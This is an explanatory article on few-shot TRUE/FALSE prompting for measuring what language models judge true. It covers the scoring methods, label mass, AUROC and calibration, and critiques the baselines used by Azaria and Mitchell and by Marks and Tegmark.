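# Few-shot TRUE/FALSE prompting as a measure of what a language model judges true

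## How the prompt is built and how the answer is scored

Few-shot TRUE/FALSE prompting is a method for measuring whether a language model judges a statement true. A researcher writes a prompt containing a few statements, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and adds a new statement with no label. The researcher then compares the probabilities the model gives to TRUE and FALSE as the next word. If TRUE is more likely, the statement counts as one the model judges true. "Few-shot" refers to the labeled examples in the prompt, and a prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot".

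The method requires only the model's output probabilities, with no further training, and it works on models that cannot follow instructions, so it has become a common measure in research on what language models know. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it on Meta's LLaMA-2 models as a baseline for classifiers trained on internal activations, and to check whether changing those activations changed the model's answer. Two researchers who test the same model on the same statement can report quite different numbers, depending on how they combine the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE into one score.

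### From logits to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. At each position it outputs one number for every token in that vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v:

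P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z(w)) over every token w in the vocabulary.

*JET* (2026), which scores candidate answers token by token, uses the same formula and specifies that the denominator includes the full vocabulary. In a TRUE/FALSE prompt, probability assigned to any other token, such as "correct", "a" or a line break, can therefore lower the scores of both labels at once.

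The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the difference is 1, the token with the higher logit is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Most then train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), base models such as GPT-3 can solve new tasks from a few examples but cannot follow arbitrary instructions without further training. An instruction-tuned model can often do a task from a plain request. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested four such models without examples in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). Their template is a question about whether a statement is true or false, followed by the statement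 and then "Answer:". A base model given the same text may well continue it with something other than an answer, such as another exam question.

### The parts of the prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, divide a few-shot prompt into a format, a set of examples and an order for those examples. Here is an invented prompt that shows all three:

```
The violin is a wind instrument. This statement is: FALSE
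The Danube flows into the Black Sea. This statement is: TRUE
Copper conducts electricity. This statement is: TRUE
Mercury is larger than Jupiter. This statement is: FALSE
The Atacama Desert is in Chile. This statement is:
```

The prompt's four example statements are short, uncontroversial and on different subjects, so that the labels track truth and little else. If every true example were about geography and every false one about music, a model could label new statements by topic rather than truth. Two of the examples are true and two are false, because three TRUE labels and one FALSE would make TRUE look like the usual answer.

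Strictly alternating TRUE and FALSE examples would be a poor choice, because a model could then predict the next label from the pattern alone. The order above avoids this, but the list still has to end on one label or the other, and Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could greatly change GPT-3's accuracy. Careful experiments therefore repeat the test with several orders.

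The cue is "This statement is:", which Marks and Tegmark also used. It shows where the label goes and has to be identical in the examples and the final line. The prompt stops right after the colon, with no trailing space, because many tokenizers attach the space to the word that follows. The spelling of the label tokens also matters, so researchers often pool variants such as "True" and "true".

The last line of the prompt holds the test statement, and the researcher changes only this line to test another statement. It helps to test statements in matched pairs, such as the Atacama sentence and a copy with "Kenya" in place of "Chile". Ahmad and colleagues built their data this way, replacing the true attribute with a false one of the same type. For each model, they then kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs in their main experiments.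 A model that answers TRUE to everything would pass no pairs, because it would get only one statement in each pair right.

The researcher runs the model once on the prompt and reads the logits of the two labels at the final position, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) uses this method to check True/False statements about images, because it leaves no free-form text to misparse and distinguishes a weak preference for True from a strong one.

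### Why base models need the examples

Without the four labeled examples, the prompt would be a sentence about a desert followed by "This statement is:". On the web, that phrase might continue with "misleading", "based on" or "an example of". The examples turn the text into a list with an obvious pattern, so its most likely continuation is TRUE or FALSE.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on six models, three of them base models, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They added up the probability that each model placed on the permitted answers to multiple-choice questions. For two labels, this sum is the label mass, P(TRUE) + P(FALSE). One example that showed the answer options raised the sum substantially for all six models, though the stronger instruction-tuned models already had a high sum without an example.

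The experiment also distinguished learning the format from knowing the answer. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, showing the models the list of options with no question raised the average probability mass on those options from 0 to about 67 percent. Adding the question raised the mass by about 3 more points and accuracy by about 12. Further examples kept increasing the mass while accuracy stayed roughly level. Two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt format that gave the lowest mass.

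These questions had a fresh set of options each time, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that examples may matter more where every item shares the same labels, as TRUE/FALSE items do. Examples in a TRUE/FALSE prompt mainly serve to show the model what kind of word comes next, and examples do not always improve accuracy. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave newer base models worked examples for medical calculations. Success rates, counted over 20 attempts per problem, rose from 52 to 72 percent for Qwen3-8B but fell from 62 to 46 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

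### Three ways to score the answer

Suppose the model has given P(TRUE) and P(FALSE) at the answer position. Researchers combine them into a single number in three main ways.

The probability difference is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). It runs from −1 to 1.

The log-odds score is log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), using natural logarithms. It has no upper or lower limit and equals 0 when the two labels are equally likely.

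The normalised score is P(TRUE) / (P(TRUE) + P(FALSE)). It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the probability the model gives to anything other than the two labels. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses this score on true and false statements, with six examples in the prompt and the letters A and B standing for "correct" and "incorrect".

The log-odds score has a convenient property, which follows directly from the softmax formula. Taking the logarithm of each probability gives:

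log P(TRUE) = z(TRUE) − log Z

log P(FALSE) = z(FALSE) − log Z

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log Z and leaves z(TRUE) − z(FALSE). The score is therefore the difference between two logits and does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Z also cancels if a researcher first sums the probabilities of several spellings of each label, since it divides both sums. Ahmad and colleagues instead average the raw logits of the spellings, because they did not want their measurements to depend on the rest of the vocabulary. The two methods give somewhat different numbers, but neither depends on Z.

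The normalised score is the log-odds score, L, on a different scale. Dividing the top and bottom of the normalised score by P(TRUE) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) computes its YES/NO score in this form and points out that the result is not the overall probability of YES. A normalised score of 0.75 means that TRUE has three quarters of the two labels' combined probability, and that combined probability may be very small.

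The probability difference, by contrast, does depend on the label mass M, the total probability the model places on the labels. It equals M × (2N − 1), where N is the normalised score and 2N − 1 measures how far the model leans towards one label.

Some worked numbers make this concrete.

| P(TRUE) | P(FALSE) | Label mass | Probability difference | Log-odds score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
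| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 4.58 | 0.990 |
| 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.988 | 6.90 | 0.999 |

In the top two rows TRUE is three times as likely as FALSE, so both rows have the same log-odds score and the same normalised score. The probability difference is ten times smaller in the second row because the two labels together have a tenth as much probability as in the first. The bottom two rows have almost the same probability difference, but the odds in favour of TRUE are 98 to 1 in one and 989 to 1 in the other, a gap that only the log-odds score shows clearly.

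Logarithms also make bias simpler to handle. If a prompt triples the odds of TRUE for every statement, a statement with odds of 1 to 2 moves to 3 to 2, and its verdict flips from FALSE to TRUE. A statement with odds of 20 to 1 moves to 60 to 1. On the log scale, both rise by log 3, or 1.10. On the normalised scale, the first rises from 0.33 to 0.60 and the second only from 0.95 to 0.98. A bias that multiplies the odds by k adds log k to every log-odds score, so subtracting that constant removes it. Real biases may not be this regular, so whether a single constant is enough needs to be tested on data.

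### Choosing between the scores

All three scores give the same verdict on whether TRUE beats FALSE, which it does exactly when the probability difference is above 0, the log-odds score is above 0 and the normalised score is above 0.5. The scores can disagree when a researcher moves the threshold, averages over statements or ranks them. If one statement has probabilities of 0.30 for TRUE and 0.10 for FALSE, and another has 0.05 and 0.005, the probability difference ranks the first higher (0.20 against 0.045), but the log-odds score ranks the second higher (2.30 against 1.10).

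The log-odds score is usually better for tracking small changes in a model's preference, especially after an intervention inside the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) covers experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model into another. The components of a transformer (the type of network behind these models) add their contributions together, and each contribution tends to shift a logit by some absolute amount. The effect of that shift on probability depends on the starting point, so raising a logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when they conflict.

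Probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), moving a token from 99 to 99.9999 percent takes a logit increase of 9.22, though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. The choice between probability and logit difference can affect what a researcher concludes about a model's workings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of a sentence's subject stood out far more in probability than in logit difference. With one way of corrupting the prompt, their ratio for that token was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference.

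Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, had the same problem with probabilities near 0 when measuring moral judgements. Shi asked three instruction-tuned models whether actions were acceptable, then added vectors to their activations to see whether the judgements changed. The score was the log of the summed probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, minus the same quantity for "Unacceptable" and "No". Shi chose a log score because the answer probabilities were close to 0 or 1, with P(Acceptable) below 0.1 for 59 percent of the benchmark items. For these items, the probability would barely have changed even where the logits moved considerably.

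Suppose the two groups of labels hold nearly all the probability and an intervention adds 2 to the log-odds score. An item that starts at a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.88, but one that starts at 0.01 rises only to about 0.07. An average of probability changes would therefore mostly reflect the items that started near 0.50.

A large log-odds shift can leave the model's answer unchanged. In one of Shi's tests, steering moved the scores of ten items by 2.61 on average but changed none of the verdicts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the score can also rise because the wrong answer became less likely, even if the right one became no more likely. General damage to the model can cause this by making its output more uniform. They advise checking each label's logit or log-probability separately.

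The probability difference is better for measuring what the model would actually output. If TRUE has a probability of 0.03, the model will rarely write it, even if FALSE is far less likely. The difference also always lies between −1 and 1, so a few statements with extreme scores cannot dominate an average as they can with log-odds. Marks and Tegmark used log-odds to find which internal states influence the answer, and the probability difference to classify statements and report the average effect of interventions.

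The normalised score suits readers and systems that need a number between 0 and 1. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a labelling system at LinkedIn that accepts a label when the normalised score for YES reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. The score ranks answers in the same order as log-odds but bunches confident answers together near 0 and 1.

### Why label mass belongs in the results

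Neither the log-odds score nor the normalised score shows whether the model was likely to answer with a label. Label probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001 give the same scores, 1.10 and 0.75, as the top row of the table. Label mass shows how likely a label was, and it takes no extra work to compute when the full set of probabilities is available.

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, ran into this problem with models that judge which of two descriptions, A or B, fits a video. They originally read the answer from the first token after the prompt. For one model, GLM-4.5V, the two labels had under 1 percent of the probability at that token, because it writes its letter slightly later, inside an answer box. Weng and Huang found the right position by letting each model write short answers, without using the correct answers to choose it. At that position, GLM-4.5V's labels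 had between 89 and 99 percent of the probability.

The effect on the results varied. On natural videos, GLM-4.5V's accuracy rose by only 2 or 3 points. In a related test, where the model scored descriptions one at a time, it preferred the correct description over one with a visibly wrong start 95.8% of the time, up from 89.4%. A low label mass is therefore a reason to check where and how the answer was read, but it does not prove that the original ranking was worthless.

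Even when label mass is high, measured accuracy can depend on where the answer is read. Another model, Molmo2-8B, had 99.99 percent of its probability on the labels at the original position, but its accuracy on one type of question still changed from 30.5 to 37.5 percent when Weng and Huang read the answer after an added "Answer:" instead.

Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a way to judge when the missing probability could change the verdict. Some of it may be on synonyms, such as "correct" for TRUE or "wrong" for FALSE. If the missing probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, giving all of it to the runner-up could not change the verdict. With only two labels, this means the verdict is safe if the winning label has more than half of the total probability. In the table above, the third and fourth rows meet this condition and the first two do not.

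Label mass also shows how well a model has understood the task. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reads the probabilities of four questionnaire options, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the sum before rescaling to measure how fully the model complied with the format. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, raw label probabilities depended more on whether the model understood the task than on its general uncertainty. Normalised probabilities gave more meaningful confidence estimates. It is best to report label mass alongside a normalised or log-odds score, so that readers don't mistake a format failure for doubt about the statement.

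### Accuracy, AUROC and two kinds of calibration

Accuracy is the share of statements whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold. If half the statements are true, guessing and always answering TRUE both give 50 percent. Accuracy depends on both the choice of threshold and how well the scores separate true statements from false ones.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate true statements from false ones, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance-level ranking and 1 means perfect ranking. Suppose three true statements have log-odds scores of 2.9, 2.1 and 1.4, and three false ones have 1.1, 0.6 and −0.3. With the threshold at 0, the model gets all the true statements right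 but only one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 67 percent. The AUROC is still 1, because every true statement scores higher than every false one. Moving the threshold to 1.25 would raise accuracy to 100 percent.

Adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC is useful when a prompt leans towards one label. This no longer helps if a researcher pools scores from prompts with different leans, because a false statement under one prompt may then outscore a true statement under another. A classifier also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. Weng and Huang's win rate similarly measures how often the correct item scores higher, but it compares each correct description only with its own incorrect alternatives.

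"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. Zhao and colleagues use it for removing a model's lean towards certain answers, which they compare to zeroing a weighing scale before use. They distinguish this from the statistical sense, in which a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Clearer names are "bias correction" for the first meaning and "confidence calibration" for the second.

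If confidence scores are well calibrated, about 80 percent of the statements with a score of 0.8 are true. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies it with 15 bins to normalised scores for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and keeps the label mass as a control. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both raw and normalised confidence but bases its main results on the normalised form, which excludes probability assigned to other text, such as punctuation and the opening words of an explanation.

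Correcting a model's bias toward TRUE or FALSE does not necessarily correct its overconfidence or underconfidence, and the reverse also holds. A model might give 0.99 to every statement it judges true and 0.01 to every statement it judges false, and be right 80 percent of the time in each direction. It has no bias toward either answer, but it is badly overconfident. A model that gives 0.5 to every statement in a balanced set has perfectly calibrated confidence, but its AUROC is 0.5. *From Generation to Scoring* warns that normalising the two token probabilities does not calibrate them either. Marks and Tegmark call their few-shot prompting "calibrated" because they set the threshold so that half of the statements were classified as true. This corrects bias, but it does not turn a score of 0.8 into an 80 percent chance of being right.

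## Azaria and Mitchell's test of OPT-6.7B, where few-shot answers were near chance

A low score on a TRUE/FALSE prompt can mean the model lacks the facts, or that the prompt and the scoring failed to elicit them. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that OPT-6.7B's few-shot answers were barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on its activations did much better. They concluded that language models internally represent whether a statement is true, even when their answers don't show it.

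Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model that predicts text well should keep some record of whether the last sentence was true, because this affects what is likely to come next. After the false sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to describe the idea as a past misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to turn to other planets. They looked for that record in OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, and used few-shot prompting to see whether the model could also label the statements as true or false.

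### The statements

The dataset has 6,084 short statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about general science. For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell filled sentence templates from reference tables. They used the row for hydrogen to make the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another, randomly chosen row to make the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the science topic, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and then the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 that at least one checker questioned.

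True and false statements are almost equally common. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) counts 464 true and 412 false statements about inventions, the only topic with a clear imbalance. Answering TRUE every time would score 53 percent there and about 50 percent on the other topics.

### The prompts and their scores

Azaria and Mitchell first asked OPT-6.7B about the statements without giving any examples, and none of their attempts exceeded 52 percent accuracy. They then put three or five labeled examples from the same topic as the test statement in the prompt and recorded the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token.

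The model tended to give "true" the higher probability, so picking the more likely label would have produced too many TRUE verdicts. To correct for this bias, Azaria and Mitchell divided P(true) by P(false) and counted a statement as judged true if its ratio was above the average. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds score.

A second baseline, which used no label tokens, compared the probability of each statement's words after "It is true that" with their probability after "It is false that", and chose the opening that made the words more likely. Long statements and rare words lower both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel out.

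The probe was a small neural network that took one layer's activations as input. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They tried five of the model's 32 layers, and layer 20 worked best on average. The table gives accuracy in percent for OPT-6.7B.

| Topic | 3 examples | 5 examples | "It is true that X" | Probe, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 54.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 81.3 |
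| Inventions | 48.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 72.7 |
| Elements | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 62.0 |
| Animals | 56.5 | 56.4 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| Companies | 55.4 | 55.4 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Science | 51.6 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| Average | 53.7 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 71.0 |

The average of 53.7 percent is close to chance but probably not luck. Random guessing on 6,084 independent statements would score within about 1.3 points of 50 percent 95 times out of 100. But many of these statements share a template or subject, so the real margin is wider. On inventions, few-shot prompting scored 5 points lower than answering TRUE every time would have. Adding two more examples made almost no difference on any topic.

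Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment with the original code in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got 53.7 percent with three examples and 53.6 percent with five. The figures are therefore reproducible, but rerunning the same code also repeats any weakness in the design, including the choice of threshold.

### Why an average threshold can mislead

Suppose four statements have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 8. Picking the likelier label would mark all four TRUE, because every ratio is above 1. A threshold at the mean, 2.9, would mark only the last one TRUE. If the statements with ratios of 1.3 and 8 are the true ones, the model has ranked both above the false ones, but the mean threshold scores only 75 percent. A threshold at the median, 1.25, would get all four right.

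The mean is a risky threshold for ratios. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so a few very high ratios can pull the mean above nearly all the others. Averaging the log-odds scores instead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In this example, the average log-odds score corresponds to a ratio of about 1.9, which is still higher than three of the four ratios.

Azaria and Mitchell write that their evaluation guaranteed equal numbers of positive and negative predictions. The rule they describe guarantees this only if by "average" they meant the median.

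On a balanced set, a threshold that labels only a quarter of the statements TRUE limits accuracy to 75 percent, however well the model ranks them, and one that labels only 5 percent TRUE limits it to 55 percent. The paper reports accuracy but no AUROC for the six topics, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the threshold.

### The sentences OPT-6.7B wrote itself

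The paper does report AUROC for a second, smaller test. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7B true statements from outside the dataset and had it write the next sentence after each, always choosing the most likely word. Removing sentences that made no factual claim left 245. Three people checked these against web searches and labeled 48.6 percent of them true. They agreed with each other 97.8 percent of the time on average.

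Few-shot accuracy on these sentences was 50.4 percent with three examples and 51.3 percent with five. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.485 and 0.482. With 245 sentences, a score unrelated to truth would usually give an AUROC between about 0.43 and 0.57, so the few-shot scores ranked the sentences no better than chance, which a badly placed threshold can't explain.

The probe did better here, though less well than on cities or companies. It reached 63.6 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76 at its best layer, now layer 28. The probe had labeled about 70 percent of the sentences true, so Azaria and Mitchell used 30 percent of them to choose a higher threshold, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71.3 percent. They did not adjust the few-shot threshold because its predictions were already evenly split.

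Azaria and Mitchell also gave the sentences to GPT-4, 30 at a time, and asked it to write "true" or "false" for each. GPT-4 scored 84.4 percent, well above the probe. The sentences were therefore clear enough to judge, and a plain question was enough for a more capable model. This doesn't show that OPT-6.7B had learned the same facts, since GPT-4 may have learned more.

### From a weak answer to hidden knowledge

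Testing for hidden knowledge requires comparing few-shot and probe accuracy in the same model. For OPT-6.7B, probes on the best layer were about 17 points more accurate than the few-shot prompts. Azaria and Mitchell also trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B, a newer Meta model of similar size, and reached 83.0 percent with its middle layer. But they ran the few-shot baseline only on OPT-6.7B, where accuracy was 53.7 percent, so the gap for LLaMA-2-7B is unknown. LLaMA-2-7B might have answered few-shot prompts well too, which would leave little hidden knowledge to explain.

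On OPT-6.7B, the few-shot prompt contained three or five labeled statements, while the probe learned from more than 4,600. The prompt's examples came from the tested topic, which should have helped, but three or five labels can't be split evenly between TRUE and FALSE, and the uneven mix may have added to the model's lean towards "true". Azaria and Mitchell don't report which labels the examples had, what order they came in, or whether other examples gave the same result. They also don't report label mass, so it is unclear whether OPT-6.7B was likely to answer with "true" or "false" at all.

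Differences between topics give another reason for doubt. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probe did well on cities and companies because OPT-6.7B had read a lot about them, and less well on elements and animals because it had read less about those. Yet the few-shot prompts did slightly better on elements and animals than on any other topic. If both methods drew on the same knowledge, they should have done best on the same topics. The few-shot differences are small, though, and may mean little.

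Servedio and colleagues point out that nothing in the dataset shows whether a model knew a given fact. A wrong answer about an obscure city may mean only that the model doesn't know the fact. Ahmad and colleagues later kept only the statement pairs that a model judges correctly. This avoids the problem, but it also removes every case in which the model might know something that its answer doesn't show.

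The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Azaria and Mitchell drew. OPT-6.7B's activations contained information that helped predict truth on new topics, but these prompts did not elicit it. A better prompt or threshold might have. Later researchers have questioned whether such probes detect truth at all.

### Later scores on the same statements

Since Azaria and Mitchell first posted their paper in April 2023, prompted answers to their statements have become much more accurate. In November of that year, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) reported asking LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a much larger model trained for conversation, directly whether the statements were true. With a prompt that encouraged honest answers, the model scored between 64.8 percent on elements and 98.4 percent on companies. These scores do not cover the full dataset, because Campbell and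 colleagues kept only statements that the smaller LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered correctly with a probability above 0.85. So even the smaller model could answer some statements on every topic correctly and with confidence.

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, tested newer models on all six topics and the 245 generated sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only slightly larger than OPT-6.7B, averaged 85.4 percent with no examples and 86.4 percent with three. On the six topics alone, its three-example average was about 87 percent, against 53.7 percent for OPT-6.7B. GPT-4o averaged 91.0 percent overall. The near-chance result therefore applies to one 2022 base model and one way of prompting it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OPT-6.7B differ in both training data and instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the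 higher score.

The gap between prompt and probe also shrank. Srey and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it scored 89.7 percent, about 3 points more than the three-example prompt. Their probe had an easier task than the original probe, because they trained it on 80 percent of the statements in each topic and tested it on the rest.

Scores on the generated sentences have risen less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 79.2 percent of them right without examples and 75.5 percent with three, and GPT-4o got 82.5 percent, slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023. Some of the remaining errors may be labeling errors. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

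Ranking has improved along with accuracy. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a few-shot prompt on the original statements. It also reports 0.59 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.94 for 3 billion, 0.96 for 8 billion and 0.98 for 70 billion, but doesn't specify which of its three methods produced these figures. So a very small recent model can still come close to chance on these statements.

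High scores on this dataset are not very hard to get, however. In *HalluciNot*, Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025) describe its statements as very short and straightforward. The false versions use randomly chosen values, so some are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which Servedio and colleagues single out. Other statements have few possible answers. For example, an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas. The dataset has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on some of the statements and their labels.

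## The Geometry of Truth experiments: a baseline classifier and a measure of interventions

Azaria and Mitchell's low few-shot scores could have come from the model, the prompts or the threshold. Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and a safer threshold to compare few-shot prompting with probes, and the prompts still did surprisingly badly. In other experiments, they altered the activations inside LLaMA-2 models and used P(TRUE) and P(FALSE) to measure how far this changed the answer. A prompt that favours one label can still be useful there, because the experiments measure the change in the score.

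### The statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted to study how models represent truth rather than how much the models have learned, so they chose facts that the models had very likely learned. Each of their own true/false datasets follows a fixed template.

| Dataset | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 1,496 |
| Spanish–English | The Spanish word [word] means [English word]. | 354 |
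| Larger than | x is larger than y. | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | x is smaller than y. | 1,980 |
| Negated cities | City statements with "not" | 1,496 |
| Negated Spanish–English | Spanish–English statements with "not" | 354 |
| Conjunctions | Two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | Two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |

The Geometry of Truth also tries to remove clues that would let a model guess. Its false city statements use each country as often as the true ones do, so a statement ending in "China" is not especially likely to be true. In the conjunctions, each half is true with probability 1/√2, about 71 percent, so the whole statement is true half the time. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with several good translations.

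Three less tidy datasets came from earlier work: 1,200 statements about companies from Azaria and Mitchell, 4,450 general claims written by a GPT-3 model, and 31,960 statements from CounterFact. Some of the general claims are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labeled true.

### Truth and likely text

A language model learns which texts are probable, and true statements are often more probable than false ones, so a method that seems to detect truth may only detect probable text. To distinguish truth from probability, Marks and Tegmark computed the correlation between the truth of statements and the log probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them.

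The correlation between text probability and truth is .85 for city statements and .95 for Spanish–English ones, so on these datasets text probability alone would be a good guide to truth. For negated statements, the correlations are −.63 and −.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false.

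A classifier that relied on text probability would therefore do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark built such classifiers by training probes on 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on the Spanish–English statements but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements often did well on the negated statements too, so they must use more than text probability.

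The correlations don't rule out other stand-ins for truth. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". In the comments on *how well do truth probes generalise*, a forum post that compared about 1,500 probes, the post's author replied to Marks that negated statements separate truth from likely text but not from what people think, and Marks agreed.

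In the interactive charts that accompany their paper, Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may represent whether a city belongs to a country. This feature correlates positively with truth in the plain city statements and negatively in the negated ones. A model that used the feature and reversed it for statements containing "not" would classify both datasets correctly, and these statements alone would make it hard to distinguish from a model that judges truth.

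### Few-shot prompting as a baseline classifier

To build the baseline, Marks and Tegmark tried different numbers of examples, then drew a few prompts with the chosen number and kept the one that performed best. They scored each statement by P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) and set the threshold so that half of the statements counted as true. They call the result a "calibrated 5-shot baseline" in *geometry of truth*, the code published with the paper.

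This threshold is the median score, so it avoids the problem with Azaria and Mitchell's average. It also removes any bias that raises every score by the same amount. But it improved accuracy by only a few percentage points, so most of the remaining errors must be ranking errors, in which a false statement scored higher than a true one.

Marks and Tegmark called few-shot prompting "a surprisingly weak baseline" and moved its results to an appendix. The probes did much better on at least some of the same statements. Every kind of probe they trained on number comparisons scored above 95 percent on the Spanish–English dataset, with both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, although the number comparisons contained no Spanish words.

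The median threshold did not give the prompts an unfair advantage over the probes. It relies on knowing that half the statements are true, but the probes had a similar advantage. Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activation from the data before applying the probes, which places a probe's dividing line near the middle of the data.

The December 2023 version of the paper prints some of the prompts. The one for cities has these five examples, in this order:

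| Position | City | Country given | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huangshi | China | TRUE |
| 2 | Lanzhou | China | TRUE |
| 3 | Suining | China | TRUE |
| 4 | Sofia | Mexico | FALSE |
| 5 | Ulyanovsk | Russia | TRUE |

Four of the five labels are TRUE, including the last. Models tend to favour the most common label in the examples and the most recent one, so both biases push the answers towards TRUE. When five examples are drawn at random from a balanced dataset, the chance of a mix at least this uneven is three in eight. The median threshold can correct for the push towards TRUE if it is equally strong for every statement.

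It can't correct a bias that varies with the statement. All three examples that mention China are labeled TRUE, so the model might favor TRUE for any statement that mentions China. That would raise the score of "The city of Baghdad is in China", a false statement in the dataset, above the scores of some true statements about other countries. The paper doesn't show whether this happened, but prompts with more varied examples would have reduced the risk.

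The printed prompts also omit the cue "This statement is:" and put the label straight after the full stop, where a model could easily start a new sentence instead. That would lower the label mass and shrink the probability difference with it. A true statement with a low label mass could then rank below a false one with a high label mass, even if the odds favoured TRUE more strongly for the true statement.

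### What choosing the best prompt does to the comparison

Picking the prompt with the highest accuracy makes few-shot prompting look better than it would with a typical prompt. Part of this gain is real, since some prompts work better than others. If the researcher chooses the prompt and reports its accuracy on the same statements, the rest is luck. Marks and Tegmark describe choosing prompts "to maximize performance" and don't mention using separate statements to choose them.

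Suppose five prompts would each get 60 percent right in the long run, and their errors are independent. The highest score among the five would average about 63 percent on 354 Spanish–English statements and about 61.5 percent on 1,496 city statements. The overestimate is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same statements. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one part of the data and reporting accuracy on the rest.

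In this experiment the bonus works against the paper's argument that probes do better, so it can't explain why the baseline was weak. The examples in the printed prompts also came from the dataset being tested, while the main probe results come from datasets the probes had not been trained on.

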